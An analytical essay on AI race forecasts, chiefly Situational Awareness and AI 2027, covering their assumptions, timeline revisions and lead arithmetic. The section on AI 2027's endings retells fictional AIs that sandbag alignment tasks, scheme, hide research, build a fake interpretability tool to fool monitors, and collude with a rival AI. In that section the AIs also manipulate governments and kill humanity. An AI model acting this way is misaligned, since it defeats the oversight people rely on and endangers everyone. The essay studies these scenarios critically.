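# The US–China AI race in published scenario forecasts and the assumptions behind it

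## The forecasts, how they were written and the terms they use

In 2024 and 2025, former OpenAI employees and independent forecasters published long accounts of how AI might come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The most widely read of these describe a race between the United States and China, with each side afraid that the other will get there first. Their conclusions about safety include that America needs a long lead to develop the technology carefully, and that rivals who hurry will lose control to their own machines. Both conclusions rest on assumptions about the race, such as how far ahead the United States is and how much China can steal. *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, set the pattern for these forecasts.

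Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties. According to Fortune (2025), he had worked for the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt, and then for a year at OpenAI, which fired him two months before the essay came out. The essay is about 50,000 words long, and Axios (2024) summarized it in ten takeaways in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, and Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on its thesis. According to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026), the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and "nearly blew up" the following summer.

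Aschenbrenner based his 2027 date for artificial general intelligence on trend lines. According to the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), the computing power behind leading models grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and the efficiency of their algorithms grows at the same rate. Together that makes about tenfold a year, before counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. Four years of such growth separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of that size, which made artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The doubtful step is inferring the abilities of a working researcher from a quantity of computation. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and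 National Security* that the date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

*AI 2027* has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and used to do governance research at OpenAI. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, he anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting platform. Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of chips and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In the story, an American company automates its own research during 2027 and China steals one of its models. The plot then splits into two endings, one where the Americans race on and one where they slow down.

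Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, publicly recommended the scenario. The project's *About Us* page thanks dozens of other reviewers, including the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, so being listed there does not imply agreement. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in episode 50 (2026), that the attention the scenario received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was less happy that so many readers focused on the year in the title and that so few responded with good scenarios of their own.

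### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Lifland said on AXRP that "far better" requires the gap between the system and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median one.

An *intelligence explosion* is supposed to carry AI from the first to the second. This is the very fast progress that follows once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. In the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, capabilities improve vastly within months or years, mostly through software, as better methods get more out of the available chips. The forecast's first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, only faster and cheaply enough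 to run in many copies. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for AI research as a whole. An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it.

To take part in the race, a country needs *compute*, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. It also needs a good model or the means to make one. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. *Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. These can leak in a conversation, whereas the weights in *AI 2027* fill several terabytes on a guarded server. RAND, an American research institute, rates a developer's security by the strongest attacker it can keep out, from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the most capable states). OpenBrain, the fictional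 American leader in *AI 2027*, starts 2026 at SL2, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has the backing of a state's intelligence services.

A *lead* is how long ago the leading project was where the follower is now. If DeepCent reaches in June what OpenBrain had in January, the lead is five months. *Spending a lead* means giving up some or all of it by slowing down to do safety work. Aschenbrenner's phrase is to "cash in" parts of the lead. Both sides are reluctant to do this because winning the race could bring a *decisive advantage*, superiority great enough for one side to impose its will on all others. The way out of the race, if there is one, depends on *verification*, the technical and inspection methods by which each party to an agreement checks that the other complies.

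Much of the quantitative forecast in *AI 2027* relies on the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, a month of work yields as much algorithmic progress as human researchers alone would make in ten months. The multiplier already allows for the time experiments take to run, so a multiplier of 10 is a stronger claim than saying that each researcher types or thinks ten times faster.

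The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of current AI progress. The rest comes from more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by about 5.5 times. The multiplier also measures speed relative to human researchers, and it doesn't remove the limits they would eventually reach. For example, if the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers run into diminishing returns and physical limits. AIs would then reach in weeks the same limits that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years.

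### A scenario is one path

A probabilistic forecast covers many outcomes, while a scenario follows one path in detail. Each added detail makes that exact path less likely. If a story has ten turns, each 80% likely given the turns before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because details make it easier to picture and so easier to believe. Lifland openly wanted some of this effect, explaining on AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real to people than an abstract argument does. He also said that in *AI 2027*, the authors gave the particular goals the AIs end up with a chance of maybe 10% or 20%.

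Choosing the most likely event at every step makes a scenario too calm. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely option never includes it, yet the chance of at least one such shock over two years is slightly above 50%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* is too calm for this reason.

The authors aimed for the most likely answer on a few large questions (timing, whether the AIs are misaligned, and how far governments get involved) and filled in the rest knowing that much of it would be wrong. Showing that a particular episode is improbable is therefore a weak criticism. A criticism matters more when it targets an assumption that most similar scenarios would also make, such as the closeness of the race.

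The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, drafting the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until it reached an ending. It then discarded that draft and started again. It reports drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The published forecasts of dates and speeds had limited influence on the story. Lifland told AXRP that the compute numbers went in early, but that the work on timelines and takeoff came late and mainly explains the reasoning behind the story, since moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

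In a tabletop exercise, people play the parties to a crisis and decide, move by move, what each will do. The version that the AI Futures Project describes on its *About Us* page takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen the weights. The designers chose that moment as the last point in their story that feels anywhere near a robust prediction. The players therefore start inside a close race, and their choices are some evidence about how people behave in one. But if the earlier rounds opened the same way, the forecasters can't have learned much from them about whether the race will be close.

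The authors wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first and thought it the more plausible. They then went back to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending to show what would most likely have to happen for humans to stay in control. Lifland said on AXRP that they tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if two or three months of delay were too little to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. They could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. In the slowdown ending, people therefore get lucky, and the text includes a notice that this ending is not a recommendation.

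*Situational Awareness* makes a recommendation as well as a forecast. Aschenbrenner expects a race and concludes that the United States must win it, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts a similar race and wants to end it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, advises pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China, along the lines of the group's later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A". He would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

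### How the dates have moved

The year 2027 was the *modal* forecast, the single most likely year, but none of the five was confident of it even at the time. The *median*, the date by which the odds reach 50%, came later because a delay could last decades. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians for AGI, as of April 2025, of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. (The group defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.) In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admitted that they had kept the earlier year partly because it would have been annoying to change, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

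Over the following months the group moved its forecasts later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The group objected that several newspapers had measured the change by comparing the old modal year with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median, two figures that are not comparable. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did find, however, that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted, at roughly 65% of the expected pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July.

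Forecasters then began to shorten their timelines. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which on that measure puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

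All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, their stand-in for AGI, will arrive before 2028. Their forecast is therefore back to about the year in the title, which they now consider an even bet. In 2025 it was only their most likely single year. The revision depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The economist Ege Erdil disagrees more. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave 2040 as his median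 for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029.

As of December 2026, AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors. In a 30 November post that Lifland quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to soon.

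## What happens in the two endings of AI 2027

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge in October 2027. In the race ending, the American project continues at nearly full speed, and an AI kills everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the project stops to repair its AI, and by 2030 the United States controls the world with the help of a superintelligence that answers to a small committee. Both endings start with the same AI, the same lead and the same rival, so their differences result from what people do next and from luck.

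### From China's push to the vote

The race starts in earnest in mid-2026. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain and short of chips. China's General Secretary has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party convince him that he can no longer ignore AI, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. Over the following year, the country's best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, with a huge new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

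Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

The stolen model helps China for a while, but OpenBrain continues to build better ones. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help invent a way for an AI to reason in long strings of numbers. The next model, Agent-3, reasons this way, so people can't read its thinking directly as they could when earlier models reasoned in English. The AI Futures Project considers this change important because, if the AIs that automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes more optimistic.

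By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and the gap looks more likely to grow than to shrink. The White House draws up plans to take rival American companies' data centres for OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to bomb Chinese data centres. A few diplomats consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. China, which is losing, would like a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats make no progress.

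In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as obstacles. OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity and of designing the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

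OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is scheming, but no proof. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of the network's internal activity also suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman and the company may not look very hard. Even the ending in which everyone dies therefore assumes some good luck, because there would have been no vote if OpenBrain had missed these signs.

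The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. China and Russia support the demand. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain has become too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials to decide whether OpenBrain may go on using Agent-4.

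The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that all of it depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. Slowing down would give up the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem far-fetched. The chief executive proposes some extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

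The committee sees the same evidence in both endings. It votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits its rules until the warning signs go away. Agent-4's goals don't change, but it becomes more careful. It now faces an alignment problem of its own, how to build a successor that shares its goals. It has 300,000 superhuman researchers for this work, compared with about ten human alignment specialists inside the secret part of the project. It gives the successor, Agent-5, the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

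Agent-5 is running inside OpenBrain by November. Three older models are supposed to monitor it, but two are too weak to follow what it does and the third, Agent-4, is on its side. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's intentions are harmless. Because Agent-5 can read the company's messages, it knows which evidence would make the committee trust it and suppresses evidence that would alarm them, while supplying the evidence that reassures them. The committee members are easy to persuade because they decided weeks earlier that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

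In the same month, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. DeepCent is now three months behind OpenBrain, and the General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their own arguments about misalignment. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the President agrees with them.

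This episode fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives a country time to be careful. The American lead has grown by half since the vote, to three months, and the people who hold it treat it as a reason to press on. Three months is still short, and they might have been more comfortable giving up part of a longer lead. But in this story the Americans refuse the pause because they expect to win, not because they fear losing.

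By the end of 2027, senior officials and generals talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. The AI Futures Project says December was probably the last month in which humans had any real chance of controlling their future. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and people who still warn about AI takeover look foolish because they have predicted so many disasters that didn't happen.

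DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The American generals, who had been uncomfortable about taking humans out of military decisions, now give in. Both countries set up special zones where AIs run the factories with few regulations, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month.

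In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace both countries' superintelligences. Consensus-1 supposedly wants both nations to flourish, but the superintelligences proposed and designed it, and it serves those two systems. It gathers power before acting against humans so that less can go wrong. By mid-2030 humans are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

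The outcome depends less on details such as the biological weapons and robot factories than on two assumptions. The first is that Agent-4 is misaligned in a way that hasty retraining hides but doesn't fix. If Agent-4 had been trustworthy, the same reckless decisions would have led to American supremacy without extinction. The second is that decision-makers keep overruling people who want to investigate further, because they fear China or hope to beat it. Those motives contribute to the committee's vote, the rejection of the Chinese offer and the arming of Agent-5. Readers who think alignment will be easy, or that a government would stop when faced with such alarming evidence, have reason to reject this ending.

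### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the vote goes the other way, partly because of public pressure after the leak. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to exchange thoughts, so they must write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five.

The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past work. At first every copy gives the same excuse, that the research is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers press for details, the copies can't coordinate and begin to contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the inside of a neural network, and that it hid the results so it could use them to make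 its successor loyal to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. Agent-4 doesn't resist, even though it is a superhuman hacker in charge of the company's security.

Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, is much less capable and thinks in English. It is still misaligned because its training was largely the same. But people can read its plans, so it can't get far in carrying them out, and they can see exactly how its goals have gone wrong. Hundreds of researchers use it as a test bed. They train a model, read its thoughts, adjust the training and repeat. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned.

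Researchers therefore solve the alignment problem in about three months, which is the second thing that has to go right. AI 2027 describes alignment as a young field without agreed methods, in which some expert will call almost any idea safe. Nothing in the scenario guarantees that reading a model's thoughts will lead researchers to a way to align it, or that they will find one so soon.

Three months is also longer than OpenBrain's lead, and by December DeepCent's AIs are about as capable as OpenBrain's. A merger keeps OpenBrain from falling behind. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over private industry, to close the superintelligence projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This more than doubles OpenBrain's share of the world's compute. According to a footnote, the merger is possible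 only because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their chips in return for a place in the leadership of the merged project. The scenario therefore assumes that people who have spent years and fortunes trying to beat OpenBrain all agree to this within a few weeks.

The merger puts enormous power in the hands of a small group, and some of its members fantasise about taking over the world. They could do it by giving the AIs secret loyalties, which later models would inherit. Nobody tries, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Anyone can also read the Safer models' reasoning, which would reveal a hidden loyalty. The committee then makes plotting harder by letting all its members see the records of everyone's conversations with the AIs. A better ending needs this restraint too, though the story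 covers it only briefly.

In December China again wants both sides to slow down. It fears that the merged American project will gain a lead that nobody can overcome, and it is considering war if it can't get a deal. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think inspection could work, but the politicians don't trust it, and neither government wants to be seen giving in. The two governments agree on nothing. The United States tightens its export controls, and China doesn't go to war.

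In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It says the United States could hold back and let China overtake it, race for an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. Safer-3 isn't certain its successors will stay under control and thinks more time would reduce the risk. The President chooses to race, which the scenario labels "We win, they lose".

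In April, four months after the vote to slow down, the project builds Safer-4, a superintelligence. AIs have written most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers can no longer keep up with the work. Some of them beg for more time and are told that DeepCent is too close behind. The situation is much like that of October 2027, with doubtful evidence, a rival close behind and a decision to continue, except that this time the AI happens to be aligned.

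The vote pauses one American project, which makes Safer-2 possible. But the race continues, because only an agreement between the two sides could stop it. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, but carries on because slowing down would put it further behind. The Americans lose their lead by slowing down alone, which gives them a stronger reason to hurry once they have an AI they trust.

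### The bargain between the AIs

By June 2028 both countries are building robot armies, and their AIs are steering the diplomacy. Safer-4 advises the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese bring laptops running DeepCent-2. The Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. China suspects a trick and agrees only to run tests on its own machines. The tests indicate that DeepCent-2 is loyal. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the discussion ends there.

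In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to spend the rest of time gathering power and compute and doing research. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space according to their strength, which gives Safer-4 most of them. DeepCent-2 doesn't much care what happens on Earth, and will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources.

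Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 then write a second treaty for the public, a generous peace agreement, and design a new AI to enforce both treaties. The new AI is called Consensus-1, as in the race ending, and both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leaders only about the peace treaty.

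The good ending depends on the hostile AI, DeepCent-2, having goals that are easy to satisfy. If it had wanted something on Earth, or had preferred to risk a war, the Americans would have had much less to offer it. A deal between two AIs isn't enough to protect humans, since in the race ending the Chinese AI makes a deal with Agent-5 and everyone dies. Humans survive the deal in the good ending because the stronger negotiator is on their side, as a result of the three months of alignment work and the merger.

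The treaty is popular, and the Vice President, who had been well behind in the polls, wins the 2028 election. In 2030 protests for democracy break out in China. When the government tries to suppress them, its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. The superintelligences had been planning the coup for years. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government named the United Nations and obviously under American control.

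In this happier ending, China's own AI betrays the state, and America's success means the end of the Chinese government. A Chinese official who read it might well conclude that China should race harder or demand a treaty much earlier. The ending may not be good for Americans either, because the members of the Oversight Committee control the AIs in 2028, and the scenario leaves open whether they will hand that power to democratic institutions or keep it for good. In a 2026 video about the group's later work, Rodriguez and Cox sum up the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power".

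### How much luck this takes

The best-known complaint about the slowdown ending is that too much goes right in it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk organisation, reviews the scenario month by month in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He speaks for himself, not the institute. He admires the scenario, and his own best guess is also that superintelligence will soon leave humans dead or as good as dead. But he considers only the race ending realistic. He writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and is best read as an exercise in hope.

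His forecasts for 2027 suggest why. He expects many serious people to dismiss the newspaper story about Agent-4 as exaggerated, and he thinks that if only 20% of Americans call AI the most important problem, most people still aren't taking it seriously. That would weaken the pressure that leads the committee to slow down. He thinks Washington might well start pulling the companies together, but that they would build models like Agent-4 before the process was finished, because the companies don't trust one another and their employees are loyal to their own bosses. He also wouldn't be surprised if China had caught up or moved ahead by August 2027, in which case the US would have no lead to use for a slowdown.

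These are only Harms's guesses, but the forecasters have since moved towards his view on one point. In 2025 he objected to giving OpenBrain a clear lead over other American companies, because he saw the leading ones as very close together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up story from AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. A rival a month behind could still hope to win, so it would presumably be harder to placate with a seat on a committee. The follow-up also drops the assumption that OpenBrain can simply shut down Agent-4 once it knows the model is misaligned.

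Any detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written, so a long list of lucky events proves little by itself. Other events could have replaced some of them. For example, if the diplomats had reached a deal in December 2027, the Americans wouldn't have needed DeepCent-2's betrayal.

The alignment breakthrough is much harder to replace. If Safer-2 and its successors had only seemed aligned, the merger would have given a misaligned AI more than twice as many chips, and the secret bargain would have been the same as in the race ending. Harms's objection is therefore strongest against the three months in which the researchers solve alignment, and weaker against the later diplomacy, where the story could have turned out well in other ways.

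In a reminder at the end of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and relies on decent people winning the power struggles. In a notice before the endings, it endorses the decision to slow down but does not endorse many of the other choices made in both branches.

The group also answers that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and it challenges them to write a scenario of their own, even one of ten pages. If the slowdown ending requires too many unlikely events, so does any company's plan to repair its AI in the middle of a race. A company could reply that it expects alignment to be easier than it is in *AI 2027*, so it would never need an emergency repair. Neither ending can settle that disagreement, because both assume that Agent-4 is misaligned.

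In July 2026, the group published its preferred path, "AI 2040: Plan A". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), "Plan A" proposes that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries building towards superintelligence slowly and in the open. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of alignment work. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the researchers have three months for that work, and the treaty comes after superintelligence.

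## How the size of the lead is calculated

The United States could be ahead because it has more chips, has better algorithms, or uses AI systems to do more of its research. Aschenbrenner attributes most of the American lead to algorithms, so it would last only as long as they stay secret. The AI Futures Project attributes most of it to chips. That would make export controls more important, because a rival that stole everything known by OpenBrain, the leading US company in its scenario, would still have too few chips to keep up.

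### What goes into the forecasts

In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. This is equivalent to 3 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit, and is twice what China had a year earlier. Huawei's chips account for 800,000 units of the increase and smuggled chips for 450,000. The remaining 250,000 come mostly from weaker chips that China can import legally. Chinese chip factories are about three years behind the best Taiwanese ones. At first, only about half of China's compute is available to DeepCent and its partners, and the rest is used for things like social media recommendations.

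By August 2027 China's share has fallen to 10%, but DeepCent now controls almost all of it. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. OpenBrain's AIs make its algorithmic research 25 times as fast, while DeepCent's AIs make its research 10 times as fast. The gap between the two companies has still shrunk from six months to two, because of a stolen model and leaked designs. That puts DeepCent ahead of every American company except OpenBrain, since the AIs the others release in July only approach what OpenBrain had in January.

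| Date in the story | Share of world AI compute | Progress multipliers | DeepCent's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China 12% | OpenBrain at least 1.5x | 6 months |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% | 25x and 10x | 2 months |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% | similar capability | none |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% | 200x and 150x | slight |

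OpenBrain's share jumps to 50% when the President merges the American projects. The company can't use the full 70% because the other chips sit in small clusters, do critical work or would be too hard to secure.

Aschenbrenner gave less weight to the American advantage in chips. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and he thought that was good enough. Huawei's version gave perhaps two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China could afford this, though he acknowledged that nobody knew how many such chips it could make. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The largest training cluster he imagined would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

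He expected the real American advantage to be in algorithms. He thought that if American companies kept their secrets, their better methods might be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times as large within a few years. He estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so a factor of 10 represents two years of progress and a factor of 100 represents four. Both are far longer than any lead in *AI 2027*.

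### How long a two-month lead lasts

The multipliers can be used to calculate how long DeepCent would take to catch up if OpenBrain stopped making progress. The calculation below is only an illustration. It ignores growth in compute and diminishing returns, and assumes that both companies pass through the same stages.

In August 2027 DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June. DeepCent's multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain's was presumably about 10 in June, and it has since risen to 25. If it rose steadily, it averaged 17.5, which makes the two-month lead equal to 35 months of progress at the pace of unaided human researchers.

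If OpenBrain stops in August, DeepCent has to do those 35 months of work at 10 times the ordinary speed, which takes three and a half months. A two-month lead can therefore allow a pause of more than two months, because the follower does the same work more slowly than the leader did. Three and a half months is somewhat too long, since DeepCent's AIs would improve along the way. If DeepCent moved as fast as OpenBrain had, it would need only two months. Including compute growth hardly changes the result, as long as compute grows equally fast at both companies. Each company's overall speed-up is then a little over half its multiplier, and DeepCent takes about 3.4 months to catch up.

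The race ending roughly agrees with this arithmetic. In November DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain, so it has reached the level OpenBrain had in August. It has done the 35 months of work in three months, at an average multiplier of about 12.

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in December, only two months after the vote, because OpenBrain's research slows down. Agent-4 speeds up research by a factor of 70, while Safer-1, the more transparent model that replaces it, has barely reached a factor of 20 in November. OpenBrain had already passed 20 in July, assuming a linear rise from 10 in June to 25 in August. Changing models uses up the whole lead, even without counting the time spent on safety research.

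Suppose instead that OpenBrain had stopped making progress in October but kept everything Agent-4 could do. Its multiplier rose from 25 to 70 between August and October, so it made about 95 months of ordinary progress in that time. If DeepCent worked at 25 times the ordinary speed, it would need almost four months to cover that and would catch up in February. What OpenBrain loses by changing models is partly temporary, because it keeps much of what it has learned. By January, Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

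After that the lead returns slowly. At 200x against 150x, OpenBrain does 50 more months of ordinary work than DeepCent in each calendar month. DeepCent can do that much work in a third of a month, so measured at DeepCent's speed, OpenBrain's lead grows by only about ten days per month and would take half a year to reach two months. Measured at OpenBrain's own speed, as a lead usually is, it grows by only a quarter of a month per month and would take eight months to reach two months.

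The slow recovery depends on a questionable pair of numbers. OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent by then, but the extra compute makes it only a third faster, even though the AI Futures Project says that compute for experiments is the main limit on research at these speeds.

Other assumptions about research give a quicker recovery. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. With equal labour, five times the compute roughly doubles the rate of progress. OpenBrain would then run at about 310x against DeepCent's 150x, and gain a full month of DeepCent's work every month. Even this estimate favours DeepCent, because OpenBrain could also use the extra chips to run more AI researchers. There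 is little evidence for either set of exponents at these speeds, but the choice between them makes a threefold difference to how fast a lead comes back, which matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to give one up.

Diminishing returns could also hurt the leader more than the follower. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is making a year's progress every week by September 2027 and will soon reach the limits of its current type of AI. Once its progress stops, its rival keeps catching up until it reaches the same limits or OpenBrain finds a way past them.

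### How far behind China is in 2026

ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. Over the previous year, the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones in performance by 10% to 15% on average. The gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. A Bloomberg analyst thought the arrival of Moonshot's Kimi showed that Zhipu's success wasn't a one-off. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% by October. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg found.

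The lead in months depends on both the percentage gap and how fast scores are rising. A 3% gap is a lead of three months if the best score rises by 1% a month, but only two weeks if it rises by 6%. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy, even if the models' abilities are as far apart as before.

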